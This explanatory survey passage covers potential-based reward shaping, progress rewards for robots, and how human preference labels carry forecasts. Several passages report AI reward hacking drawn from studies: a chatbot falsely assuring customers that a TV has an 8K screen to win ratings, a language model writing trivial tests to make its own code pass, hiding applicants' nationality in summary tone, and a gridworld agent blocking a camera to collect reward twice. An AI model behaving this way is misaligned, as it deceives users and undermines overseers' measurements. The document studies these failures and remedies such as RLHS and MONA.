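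The early experiments by Ng and colleagues used guesses of this kind. In one, an agent crossed a grid where each move earned a reward of -1 and went in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal gains roughly 0.8 squares per move, so they set the potential to minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential. On another grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and they based the potential on an estimate of the steps remaining, given the number of flags already collected. Both potentials use knowledge of the dynamics, but neither changes which policy is best.

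### Why other bonuses are unsafe

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that potential-based shaping is the only kind of bonus that is safe in every environment. To see why, suppose the total discounted bonus from a state s is always the same amount, B(s), whatever happens afterwards. The bonus for a step from s to s′ must then be B(s) − γB(s′), which is potential-based shaping with Φ = −B. So if a bonus does not have this form, two courses of behaviour from some state must collect different totals. In an environment where these are the only two options and the true rewards slightly favour the one with the smaller bonus, adding the bonus would reverse the choice.

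Other bonuses can be harmless in an environment the designer knows well. If the bicycle's reward had added 0.5 to each forward move instead of 3, going forward and back would still have lost 1.5, and riding to the goal would have remained the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) derives the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. But an engineer who relies on such a result must recheck it whenever the environment changes, which the potential-based form does not require.

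*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines automatically generated reward functions, notes that a one-time bonus for a milestone avoids repeated collection but can still change which course of behaviour is best. In the corridor, suppose an engineer gives the robot a bonus of 2 the first time it takes a step towards the dock. The best plan is now to take that step and then turn back to fetch the parcel, a detour its owner never wanted. With γ at 0.9, this plan is worth 2 + 3.49 = 5.49, compared with 4.30 for going straight to the parcel.

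### The most helpful potential

If the potential works as a first guess about value, the ideal guess is the optimal value itself, V*. The expected reward for taking action a in state s then becomes

r(s, a) + γ × average of V*(s′) − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a)

This is the optimal advantage. In the corridor, the first step towards the parcel now earns 0.9 × 4.78 − 4.30 = 0, and the first step towards the dock earns 0.9 × 3.87 − 4.30 = −0.82. These are the two advantages from the original example, but the robot now receives them as immediate rewards. It no longer has to look ahead, because the action with the highest reward at each step is also the best in the long run. Klassen notes that the optimal value of every state becomes zero, which would make learning easy, and suggests approximating V* to find good potentials.

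The most helpful potential therefore contains a lot of information about the dynamics, yet the theorem guarantees that it does no harm even if the environment changes. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' warning that the advantage is a "heavily entangled" reward, because the shaping formula uses the state the agent actually reaches, while a stored advantage records only the action it chose.

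Suppose the parcel is to the left, but a technician wires the robot's motors backwards, so the command "left" moves it right, towards the dock. The shaping formula uses the robot's new position and penalizes it by 0.82. A stored table of advantages still gives 0 for "left", because that was the best action before the rewiring. The robot can therefore learn to avoid the mistake from the formula but not from the table. This is why an advantage learned from data and used as a reward can mislead an agent after a change like this.

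### What plain progress pays for

Many robot reward models estimate how far a task has advanced, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. The obvious way to turn such an estimate into a reward is to pay the increase, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This looks almost the same as potential-based shaping and differs only in lacking the factor γ. The missing factor matters, as a small rearrangement shows:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

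The part in square brackets is potential-based, so over an endless course of behaviour it adds up to −Φ(s₀) and favours no policy. The rest pays the agent a fraction of its current progress at every step. The whole return is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)(Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …)

An agent that maximises this sum will try to spend as much time as possible in high-progress states, with earlier steps counting more. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen et al., 2025) derives the same result and calls it a "semantic trap", in which a robot prefers a safe, nearly finished state to a risky attempt at finishing.

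Suppose a robot has reached progress 0.9 on an insertion task. It can stall, or it can try a last move that completes the task with probability p and otherwise drops its progress to 0 permanently. If the reward is the plain increment in progress, stalling earns 0. Trying gains 0.1 with probability p and loses 0.9 otherwise, an average of p − 0.9. The robot therefore stalls unless the last move succeeds more than 90% of the time.

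Now suppose γ is 0.95, completing the task earns 1, and the shaping is potential-based, with the potential set to 0 once the task is complete. A successful try earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and a failed one loses 0.9, so trying is still worth p − 0.9, where p is the chance of success. But stalling now loses 0.9 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.045 per step, a discounted total of 0.9 if it continues forever. Trying is therefore better than stalling by p, however small p is.

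| Reward | Stall for ever | Try the last move | The robot tries if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion only | 0 | p | p > 0 |
| Plain increments | 0 | p − 0.9 | p > 0.9 |
| Plain increments and completion | 0 | 2p − 0.9 | p > 0.45 |
| Potential-based shaping and completion | −0.9 | p − 0.9 | p > 0 |

The last row is the first row with 0.9 subtracted from both options, as the theorem requires. The third row shows that adding a completion reward to plain increments halves the minimum success rate at which the robot will try, but only the correct form of shaping removes the reluctance entirely.

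Plain increments treat progress of 0.9 as nine-tenths of a success, so it isn't worth risking that progress on a doubtful last move. But a connector pushed nine-tenths of the way into its socket is usually useless to the owner. Tan and colleagues write that plain increments encourage the agent not to complete the task, which is a little too strong, because a robot that was certain to succeed would finish to gain the last 0.1.

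A worse problem arises when the reward at every step is the progress itself and the episode ends on completion. At a γ of 0.95, stalling at 0.9 progress is then worth 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, while finishing gives a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards. The robot would therefore avoid finishing even if it were certain to succeed. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts and delayed endings.

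The stalling also depends on what the progress estimate measures. If the potential at the last stage were the true chance of success, p, instead of 0.9, an attempt under plain increments would gain 1 − p with probability p and lose p otherwise. The average would be 0, the same as for stalling. The robot at 0.9 stalls because its model measures how much of the usual route the robot has completed, and a difficult move can remain when nine-tenths of the task is done.

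### Robo-Dopamine

Tan and colleagues built a robot training system based on this analysis and tested what happens without the safe form. Their reward model is a vision-language model that receives a description of the task and images of a typical start and finish. It compares two sets of camera images, "before" and "after", and estimates how far the robot has moved towards completing the task.

They trained it on 35 million examples from about 3,400 hours of video of real robots, simulated robots and people. Annotators marked the moments that divide each expert demonstration into sub-tasks. The software then sampled the same number of points from each sub-task and gave the i-th of M points a progress value of i/M. Progress therefore means position along an expert's route. It resembles a temporal distance to the goal, rescaled so that every sub-task counts equally.

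The model predicts changes in progress, scoring a forward change as a share of the remaining route and a backward change as a share of the route already covered. Moving from 0.6 to 0.8 covers half of what was left and scores +50%, while slipping from 0.6 to 0.45 loses a quarter of the progress made and scores −25%. This scale keeps the total between 0 and 1 however many predictions are added up. To limit drift, the software averages three estimates of progress: one built up step by step, one measured from the start, and one measured back from the goal.

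Before training a robot on a new task, Tan and colleagues adapt the model using a single human demonstration. The robot then practises with the reward

r = r_gold + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r_gold is 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. On eight real-robot tasks, which included capping a pen, folding a towel and fitting a block onto four pegs, the trained policies succeeded 95.2% of the time. Training on a completion reward alone reached 68.0%, and imitating 50 demonstrations reached 9.8%. The robots needed about 150 practice attempts, or around an hour.

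On ten simulated tasks, the final success rates were nearly equal, at 81.0% with shaping and 79.9% with the completion reward alone. But the shaped agent needed only 395 attempts to reach four-fifths of its final rate, compared with 560 for the other. This roughly fits the theorem, since shaping should change how fast an agent learns but not which policy is best. The larger gap on real robots doesn't contradict the theorem, because an agent with little time to practise may never get near its best policy.

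The model's progress estimate could also fall when something went wrong. In one demonstration, a person moved the target board while the robot was inserting a block. The robot missed, and its estimated progress dropped sharply. It then realigned the block and completed the insertion.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Tan and colleagues removed them one at a time on three real-robot tasks:

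| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 85.0% |
| Progress estimated only step by step | 70.0% |
| Progress measured only from the start | 65.7% |
| Progress measured only from the goal | 62.5% |
| No adaptation to the new task | 63.2% |
| No policy-invariant shaping | 41.3% |

Removing the policy-invariant shaping hurt performance the most. Tan and colleagues report that the robots learned to reach "good-enough" states and stagnated there, as their derivation predicts. This is among the most direct evidence that rewarding a robot for being close to the goal can make it stop there instead of reaching the goal. At the γ of 0.98 that they used on real robots, the missing factor changes the reward by at most 0.02 on any step, so the effect comes from a small error accumulating over a long stall.

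The experiment leaves the size of the effect uncertain. Tan and colleagues give one average over the three tasks and do not count how many failed attempts ended in a stall. They also do not say whether the weakened version kept the completion reward. If it did not, some of the drop from 85.0% to 41.3% comes from losing that reward, which in the worked example accounts for half of the change in the robot's willingness to try. Nor do the results establish that plain increments are worse than no shaping. The completion reward alone reached 68.0%, well above 41.3%, but on a different set of tasks.

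### When an attempt ends

The proof relied on the leftover term, γ^T Φ(s_T), shrinking to zero, which requires a task that never ends. In practice, training uses attempts of limited length. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) describes the leftover term as a bias, because the final state depends on the policy. Its size depends on γ and the number of steps. Discounted to the start of a 200-step attempt, a final potential of 1 adds 0.00004 to the return when γ is 0.95, but 0.13 when γ is 0.99.

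Near the end of an attempt, the leftover potential matters at any γ. Suppose the robot is at progress 0.9 with 20 steps left before a timeout, and γ is 0.95. If it stalls until the timeout and the software leaves the final potential at 0.9, its shaping rewards add up to 0.9 × 0.95²⁰ − 0.9 = −0.58 instead of −0.9. Trying at once is still worth p − 0.9, so stalling earns more unless p is above 32%, even though every step uses the correct formula.

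In 2017, Grześ proposed fixing this by setting the potential of the last state to 0 however the attempt ends. Any shaping reward the stalled robot still has is then subtracted at the timeout, and its total returns to −0.9. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that this makes the potential depend on time, since the same state has its normal potential in the middle of an attempt and 0 at the end.

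*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that, when only the goal earns a reward, removing the final potentials gives every failed attempt from a given start the same return. An attempt that came within one step of the parcel scores no better than one that went the wrong way. An algorithm that learns from individual steps can still use the shaping rewards along the way, but one that compares only whole attempts learns nothing from its failures. The paper's method deliberately keeps the final potentials, giving up the exact guarantee in return for more guidance.

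The end of an episode also explains why the robot paced the corridor for ever when its reward model added 2 to every step. In an endless task, that bonus would be harmless because it is potential-based shaping with a potential of −20 everywhere, since 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2. But fetching the parcel ended the episode at a potential of −20 instead of 0. If the robot had also received the bonuses it gave up by finishing, fetching the parcel would have been worth 24.30, compared with 20 for pacing.

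Dropping the discount does not avoid these problems. When γ is 1, plain increments and potential-based shaping are the same, and both sum to the final potential minus the initial one. The theorem then requires an end state that the agent reaches under every policy, as Klassen explains, and that state must have a potential of 0. A robot that can stall forever breaks the first condition. Even with a completion reward of 1, at progress 0.9 it would earn 0 for stalling and p − 0.9 for trying, so it would stall as it did with plain increments.

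Tan and colleagues prove their guarantee for attempts that never end. They use the same formula at the last step and give no rule for the potential at completion or at a timeout. At completion, this does little harm, because it makes every success worth nearly 2 instead of 1. At a timeout, the result depends on the learning software. If the software treats the timeout as the end of the task, a robot at progress 0.9 with 20 steps left would stall unless its last move had more than about a 30% chance of success, with their γ of 0.98. If the software instead estimates what the robot would have earned by continuing, the leftover potential disappears and so does the incentive to stall.

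### Potentials that change

The cancellation also requires each step to subtract exactly the number that the previous step added. A learned potential can break this if the developers keep training the model while the agent acts. Suppose the model puts a state at 0.5 when the robot arrives and at 0.6 when it leaves. The robot gains 0.5 on arrival and loses 0.6 on leaving, so it ends up 0.1 lower only because the model changed. If the estimate falls instead, the robot gains reward. With many such updates, some states will give more reward than others for reasons unrelated to the task.

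The solution for a potential that changes over time is to record its value on arrival at a state and subtract that same value on departure. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko for the point that changing potentials need an explicit structure, so a guarantee for them does not extend to arbitrary bonuses that vary over time. The Robo-Dopamine system avoids this problem by adapting to a new task before the robot starts to practise. Systems that update the reward model and the policy in parallel, as Christiano and colleagues did, would have to deal with it if they used the reward model as a potential.

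Robo-Dopamine has a milder complication. One of its three progress estimates builds on the previous score, so the same arrangement of objects can receive different scores depending on how the robot got there. The terms in the sum still cancel as long as the software reuses each score, because the proof works for any sequence of numbers. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* extends the method to potentials that depend on arbitrary variables, including the history of the attempt. Learning may still be harder, since situations that look identical can produce different rewards.

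A potential that depends on actions as well as states can change which action looks best. If the shaping term is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action, the discounted terms sum to −Φ(s₀, a₀) over an infinite trajectory. This sum depends on the agent's first action, so each action's Q-value shifts by a different amount, and the action with the highest shaped Q-value may not be the best one. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the agent must remove such potentials from its final Q-values before it compares actions. It also reports that one method for converting arbitrary bonuses into potentials turned out to change the optimal policy, as Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022.

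### Who decides that the task is complete?

Even perfect reward shaping preserves only the policy that is best for the original reward. In Robo-Dopamine, the original reward also comes from the progress model. Tan and colleagues count a task as complete when estimated progress reaches 0.95, so that robots can practise without constant human supervision. The theorem therefore guarantees that shaping preserves the goal of reaching a state the model scores at 0.95 or more, whether or not the owner would call the task done.

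How often the two differ depends on the model's accuracy. Tan and colleagues tested the model on 180 recorded attempts at stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a desk, split equally between successes, partial successes and failures. It classified 92.8% correctly, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5, which often misclassified near misses as successes. But this test used a different rule, which required a final progress above 0.8 and a high average over the last third of the attempt. The recordings were also fixed, whereas a robot in training searches for whatever earns the reward, so it is likely to find states that the model scores too highly more often than the test suggests.

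Tan and colleagues recognise this danger and offer an optional safeguard. The software compares the progress measured from the start with the progress measured back from the goal. The two usually agree in familiar states and tend to diverge in unfamiliar ones. When they diverge, the software keeps its estimate close to the previous one. The check can't catch an error that both estimates share. For example, a block may look fully seated from every camera but rest on top of a peg. If the model gives that block a progress of 0.96, the policy that earns the most reward is to leave it there, and the shaping will help the robot learn to do so sooner.

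## Do people's preference labels already include what is reachable?

Distance can get into a reward model unnoticed through the people who compare clips to train it, even if no engineer adds a distance term. They may prefer a robot's first step towards the parcel to one towards the dock, although neither step earns any reward. If so, their answers include a forecast of what the robot can reach, and a reward model fitted to those answers will include it too.

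### Two accounts of a choice

The usual Bradley–Terry formula compares clips by partial return, R, the sum of the rewards within a clip:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(R(A) − R(B)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare clips by regret instead. The regret of a clip is how far its actions fall short of the best available ones, added up over its steps:

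regret = sum of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] = −(sum of A*(s, a))

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret(B) − regret(A))

A clip that contains only best actions has a regret of 0, and every mistake adds to it. If actions always have the same result and there is no discounting, the values in the middle cancel:

regret = V*(first state) − [R + V*(last state)]

This is what the agent could have expected at the start, minus what it collected and can still expect at the end.

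The simplest example is a grid in which every step earns −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The agent takes two steps away from the goal in the first clip and two steps towards it in the second. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual formula predicts that people choose each clip half the time. If the agent starts d steps from the goal, the first clip has a regret of −d − (−2 − (d + 2)) = 4 and the second a regret of −d − (−2 − (d − 2)) = 0, so the regret formula predicts that people choose the second clip 98% of the time.

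Another pair of clips shows a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends, so it has no penalty. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape and gets a small penalty. Partial return is higher for the car that is about to crash.

The accounts also differ on whether luck affects people's rankings. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. People who always choose the better outcome will rank a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so we can't tell from their rankings whether the robot should gamble. People who judge by regret will rank the gamble above the safe action if the prize is 11 and below it if the prize is 9, whether the gamble was won or lost.

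Knox and colleagues proved a general version of this. With unlimited comparisons, answers based on regret always determine the best policies, while answers based on partial return sometimes don't. A forecast in the labels can therefore be useful, as long as the software treats it as a forecast.

### What people did in the delivery task

To test which account fits real people, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them to drive a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. The instructions said that reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and either ended the trip. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, with small additions for coins and deductions for roadblocks. After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers discarded the answers of people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812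 comparisons from 50 people.

They then measured how well each formula predicted answers they had held back. The average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. This means partial return typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 54% and regret about 57%, compared with 50% for the coin. Regret fits better, but neither formula predicts individual answers well.

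A second test checked for the forecast directly, using pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. The correlation was at least 0.3 and very unlikely to be due to chance. They were evidently taking into account what the van could do after the clip ended.

The choice of formula also affected the policies learned from the answers. The regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often with training sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons, while both formulas always did with 180 or more. This comparison gave partial return an advantage, because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the clips specifically to help it. Without those clips, partial return led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

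The participants in the delivery experiment knew the rewards and the rules of the grid, which made looking ahead fairly easy. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret account assumes evaluators know the advantage or can estimate it, and proposes a formula between the two accounts. People watching an unfamiliar robot may have little idea which action was best, and the experiment can't show how they would answer.

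### Changing the answers by changing the question

If people can judge in either way, a developer might be able to choose which one they use. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways of steering people in the delivery task: showing them each clip's partial return or regret, training them to calculate it, and rewording the question. The reworded question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?"

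| Method | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, same task | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new task | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes, small | Not significant |

Training people to use regret may have failed to carry over to the new task because calculating regret tired them. There was also less room for improvement, because in that task the answers of people without special training already fitted the regret formula better than the answers of people trained in partial return fitted the partial return formula. People seem to look ahead by default.

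Training people to follow a formula doesn't guarantee a better reward model. In the original task, people trained to use partial return gave answers that fit that formula better, but the rewards learned from their answers led to worse behaviour than those learned from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to limits on what partial-return answers can determine. Labels that leave out the forecast carry less information about which policies are good.

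Most groups had only nine or ten people, so the failures to find an effect are weak evidence that none exists. The effects that were found still show that people who want the same things can label the same clips differently, since everyone had learned the same dollar amounts.

### What people believe the agent can do

Regret compares an action with optimal behavior, but a person labeling preferences might have a less capable agent in mind. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one that sometimes swerves. The paper proposes replacing the optimal advantage in the regret formula with the advantage under the policy the person believes the agent will follow after training.

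Their experiment manipulated that belief. Some participants first watched a simulated self-driving car handle traffic well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, and both drove legally. After filtering, each group contained 46 people. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group.

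The crash video might also have changed what people wanted by making them care more about safety. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car still needed, and those who had seen the crash described a less capable car. This is evidence that the video changed their beliefs about the car, but it doesn't rule out a change in what they wanted.

A simulation shows why labellers' beliefs about an agent's control matter. An agent crossed a grid with cliffs, and software labelled its clips on the assumption that it would make a certain proportion of its moves at random. When half of the agent's moves were random, labels based on perfect control taught it to walk near the cliffs. Its average return was −8.45, compared with −7.36 for labels based on the true rate. But when only 10% of its moves were random, labels based on the true rate led to a lower return than those based on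 perfect control (1.47 compared with 3.11).

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people representative examples of the agent's current behaviour before they answer. This would make the forecast in the labels more accurate, but it would also tie the labels more closely to one agent at one stage of its training.

### Using an advantage as a reward

When people judge by regret but the software assumes they judge by partial return, it gives each step a score, g, that approximates the optimal advantage. The engineer then treats g as a reward and trains a policy to maximise the sum of g across steps.

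Knox and colleagues (2023) first considered the case where g is exactly the optimal advantage. The best actions then earn 0 and all others earn less, so the agent maximizes its return only by choosing a best action every time. The best policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor.

The comparisons do almost nothing to correct one kind of error in a fitted g, a constant added to every score. As with ordinary rewards, this constant changes none of the predictions for clips of equal length, so the comparisons don't keep the best action's score at 0. In the grid where every step has a reward of −1, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. If all the fitted scores are 1.5 too high, the two steps score 1.5 and −0.5, so going forward and back adds 1 to the total. Without discounting, an agent can repeat this for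 an unlimited total and never reach the goal.

If every score is 0.5 too low, each step lowers the agent's total, so the agent does best by ending the episode quickly. This suits a delivery task, but a robot that should patrol a building indefinitely would try to end its patrol.

Knox and colleagues predicted that the result depends on the loop with the highest total score, where a loop is a stretch of behaviour that starts and ends in the same state. If that total is positive, the agent will repeat the loop for ever, and if it is negative, the agent will end the episode, even in a task that ought to continue. They compared this agent with one that acts greedily on g, choosing the action with the highest score in each state without adding up future scores. A constant error can't affect the greedy agent because it changes the scores of all actions equally.

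The test's 1,080 runs covered 90 small gridworlds, training sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 comparisons, clips of one and two steps, and answers with and without random noise. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the highest-reward loop correctly predicted which agent did better, and in the other two, both agents were near-optimal. The greedy agent didn't always do better, because a bias towards ending an episode can help in a task that should end.

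Mistaking the advantage for a reward therefore made no difference in 93% of the runs. This may help explain why the standard method works well in practice even though partial return describes people's preferences poorly. But all the labels in these runs came from simulated people who followed the regret formula, so the 93% isn't an estimate for human labels.

One remedy is to include what happens after termination. If a clip reaches the end of an episode early, the software fills the remaining steps with the agent staying in the final state, where each step has a reward of 0. Ordinary steps are then compared with steps whose reward is known, which limits the constant. In 30 gridworlds, this moved the best action's score closer to 0 at every size of training set and greatly improved the agent that used g as a reward. The scores still didn't reach 0, and Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary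 bias for or against ending the episode often remains.

The engineer could instead subtract each state's highest score from all the scores in that state. This removed every difference between the two agents in the 90 gridworlds. Knox and colleagues still advise against it, because if people had judged by partial return, g would be a real reward and the subtraction could change which policy is best.

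Another option is to fit a policy directly to people's preference labels, without learning a reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) does this with Contrastive Preference Learning, which relies on the link between the optimal advantage and the optimal policy. The agent then has no learned reward to collect by going in circles.

### Using a value as a reward

Labels that look ahead can also produce a value, which is more dangerous. In the corridor, using the values of 4.30 and 3.24 as rewards on arrival discounts distance twice. This reduces them to 1.85 and 2.62, so the robot goes to the dock. The result is worse still if the reward model rewards the robot with the value of every position it passes through. The value is 9 one step from the parcel and 8.1 two steps away. Pacing between these two positions for ever gives a discounted total of about 77, while picking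 up the parcel gives 9 and ends the episode, so the robot will never pick it up.

The robot avoids both mistakes by acting greedily on the values, which means choosing the action with the largest action value, Q, at each step. From the starting point, Q is 4.30 for a step towards the parcel and 3.49 for a step towards the dock, so the robot heads for the parcel. Beside the parcel, Q is 9 for picking it up and 7.29 for stepping back. Each action value already includes the whole discounted future and the robot only has to compare them, so it never discounts the same distance twice or collects the same prospect repeatedly.

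Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* how ordinary preference learning can turn values into rewards. They assume that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, the partial return plus the value of the last state. If two clips start in the same state and the environment is deterministic, this is equivalent to judging by regret, because the value of the first state cancels. They prove that if people compare single moves this way and the reward model scores only states, the fitted reward is the value function plus a constant.

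If people label a state partly by what it could lead to, a reward model that scores only states has to include that forecast in the state's score, and the agent can collect it on every visit. A model that also scores actions could represent the advantage instead.

Even a small share of value in the reward can ruin the policy. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that spends most of its time in an ordinary state, which earns 0. When it tries to leave, it has a 1 in 15 chance per step of reaching an intermediate state, which earns −1. It can stay there or go on to the goal, which earns 20 and returns it to the ordinary state. The best policy always moves on and earns an average of 1.12 per step. If the reward is instead 13% value and 87% true reward, the best policy under that reward is to stay in the intermediate state forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average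 possible.

This example is fragile because the agent can't visit the goal often and can remain in a penalised state that leads to it. Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder and fetch a key, but under a reward learned from people, it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Their explanation fits the behaviour, but nobody has confirmed it by removing the forecast from that reward and retraining the agent, and their proof covers only the three-state example.

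*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes keeping the forecast out of the reward by fitting people's answers with the bootstrapped return, which has separate terms for the reward and the expected future. It shows that software can then infer people's goals even if their beliefs about the future are wrong.

### Advice that nobody has tried yet

Chatbots mostly avoid the looping problem, because developers usually treat each answer as a single action and don't add up scores over later turns. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that choosing the answer with the highest score is also the right way to use an advantage. Confusing an advantage with a reward would therefore matter only if developers began to add up scores over a conversation.

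A rater's forecast can still be wrong. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people who judge a chatbot's answer look ahead and compare it with better answers they imagine. To judge advice, they have to forecast what will happen if somebody follows it. Unlike a robot, a chatbot can change that forecast by what it says.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem with a shopping chatbot. The customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, but only the chatbot can see the full product details. If the customer rates the chatbot right after the conversation, it gets a good rating for falsely assuring them that the television has an 8K screen. As the chatbot was trained on such ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while their actual benefit fell.

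Their remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), delays the rating until the rater has seen a simulated outcome. A language model simulates what the customer buys and whether the product meets the customer's requirement. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot's claims don't affect the simulated product's features, so a false claim no longer improves the rating.

Liang and colleagues tested the trained chatbots with 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten used one trained with hindsight. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then return their purchase. The benefit score was 0 for buying nothing and −1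 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the two chatbots apart at the point when developers usually ask for a rating. Once they knew the outcome, their ratings of the two differed by more than a point. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings left the average customer worse off than if they had bought nothing.

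The participants tested the finished chatbots, but the training labels came from Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that played the customers and simulated the outcomes. Hindsight therefore moves the forecasting from the rater to the simulator. The outcomes were easy to simulate in this case because a television either has an 8K screen or doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that advice with long and complicated consequences would need a more elaborate simulation.

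### Keeping the forecast but shortening the horizon

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take the opposite approach. They want the reward to contain a person's forecast, and they prevent the agent from planning beyond it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent chooses the action that maximises its immediate reward plus all the rewards it can expect later. A MONA agent maximises only

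immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future. This is close to acting greedily on a value. The overseer supplies the value and the agent never adds up future approvals, so it has no reason to pace beside the parcel.

MONA's main purpose is to prevent an agent from exploiting a faulty reward through a multi-step plan. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests covered whether they were correct but not whether they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that made the second stage easy. It received high rewards, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, which used exactly the same rewards for each step, the model received lower rewards in training, but its code did better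 on the thorough tests.

Farquhar and colleagues used a small gridworld to vary both the agent's horizon and the quality of the forecast. The agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the block fall in. If the agent first blocked the camera with a second block, it could push both in and collect the reward twice. The approval, which served as the forecast, came from the values of a policy that did the task as intended. An agent that looked one step ahead followed that policy, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but they still found a horizon at which it succeeded without cheating.

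MONA depends on the approval being a forecast rather than an observed outcome. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with simulated loan applications. A language model summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. They constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, and MONA prevented this. When they replaced the approval with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision, the hidden signals came back, because summaries that revealed the nationality led to better decisions and so to higher approval.

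This result is a direct argument against hindsight feedback. Liang and colleagues distrust the rater's forecast because the chatbot can distort it, while Farquhar and colleagues distrust outcomes because an agent can manipulate how they are measured. Neither method solves both problems. A MONA agent can still gain approval by convincing the overseer that a bad action will turn out well, and RLHS rewards whatever produces a good simulated outcome, even if the rater wouldn't have approved of the means in advance. Farquhar and colleagues consider forecasts the safer choice for future systems that far exceed human abilities, as long as developers use other methods to detect single actions that fool the overseer.

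Relying on forecasts also limits what an agent can learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have given that move little approval, so a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it.

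## Does teaching a reward model the dynamics help it learn what people want?

A simulated walker may take 500,000 steps while it learns to walk. If a person compares 50 pairs of 50-step clips, the labels cover at most 5,000 of those steps, and an ordinary reward model never trains on the other 99%. A reward model that also learns to predict the next state can train on the unlabeled steps too. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) introduced this method, called REED, and Metcalf and colleagues tested it more fully in 2024.

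### Two tasks for the same features

In REED, one encoder turns the state into a list of numbers, f(s), and another does the same for the action. A third network combines the two lists into z(s, a), which then serves two purposes:

predicting the next state: g(z(s, a)) ≈ f(s′)

predicting the reward: r̂(s, a) = tanh(w · z(s, a) + b)

Here g and the reward layer are each a single linear layer, with a tanh function on the reward layer's output to keep rewards between −1 and 1. Neither layer can do much calculation, so z(s, a) has to contain the useful information in a form that a linear layer can use.

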